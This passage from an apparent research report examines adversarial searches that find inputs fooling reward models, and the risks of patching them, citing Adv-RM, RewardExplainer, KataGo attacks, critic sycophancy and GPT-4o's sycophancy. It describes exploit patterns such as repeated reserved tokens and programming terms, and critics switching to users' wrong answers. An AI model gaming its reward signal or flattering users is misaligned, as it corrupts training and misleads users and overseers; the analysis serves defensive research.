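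One printed example repeats reserved tokens and fragments of several languages, while the other repeats programming terms such as "Concat" and "Enumeration". A critic that learned to reject one pattern might still accept the other, though nobody has tested this. In this version the critic also reads the attacks after normal conversion to text, so they don't depend on passing token numbers directly from one model to another.

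The search can discard errors that the critic shares with its judge. A developer could look for these errors by having people or another independent judge label a random sample of the discarded responses. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the error rate among all discarded responses would probably be below 1%.

Mislabelled examples go into the patch and make up a larger share of it as the critic improves. In the earlier example, the judge was wrong in 3% of comparisons where the critic was right. If patching reduced the critic's correctable errors from 5% to 1% without teaching it the judge's mistakes, three-quarters of the remaining disagreements would have the wrong label. Further rounds of patching would then mostly do harm unless the judge also improved. Dai and colleagues sorted the 12,147 exploits from their experiments into categories of rubric failure and needed a separate category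 for incorrect fixes.

A patch can also lead to the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues studied, which shows up in the outputs of optimised policies. A drop in one benchmark category is weaker evidence of it. After He and colleagues' patch, the Skywork critic's sycophancy score fell from 79.5% to 77.1%, while its overall score on RewardHackBench rose. The percentages fit a category of 210 pairs, so the drop would be five pairs. Fine-tuning on ordinary pairs lowered the score slightly more, to 76.2%, so the targeted examples probably didn't cause the drop.

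A patch can introduce errors. Fein and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by removing the direction in a critic's representation that separates agreement with the user from disagreement. They measured how often the critic switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that the user suggested. For one critic from the Allen Institute for AI, this rate fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. On school mathematics, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, which a test on MMLU alone would have missed.

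RewardExplainer's patch may carry a similar risk. One of the six biases that He and colleagues identified was a preference for answers with precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". The patch trains the critic not to reward invented numbers by adding such statements to rejected responses. But the critics that Fein and colleagues tested already penalised honest expressions of doubt. Unless the training data also include good answers with justified uncertainty, the patch could create or worsen that bias. The reported benchmark results do not include a separate score for it.

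### Searches by the developers of reward models

Most of these studies attack reward models that other organisations developed, or small ones that the researchers trained themselves. Adv-RM is partly an exception, because most of its researchers worked at NVIDIA and NVIDIA had released two of the three large reward models they attacked.

The paper reports searching those two models for errors but patching only much smaller critics. Its results therefore don't show whether about 1,000 examples per round would be enough to patch a large model, or whether a new attacker would fail against that model once patched. The paper also doesn't say whether NVIDIA uses such searches before it releases a reward model.

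KataGo has a fuller public record because outside researchers attacked the networks that its developers had repaired. OpenAI's account of sycophancy in GPT-4o concerns a production language model, but it explains a problem that became clear after release. The Adv-RM and KataGo studies instead measured how often an attacker could exploit a particular critic.
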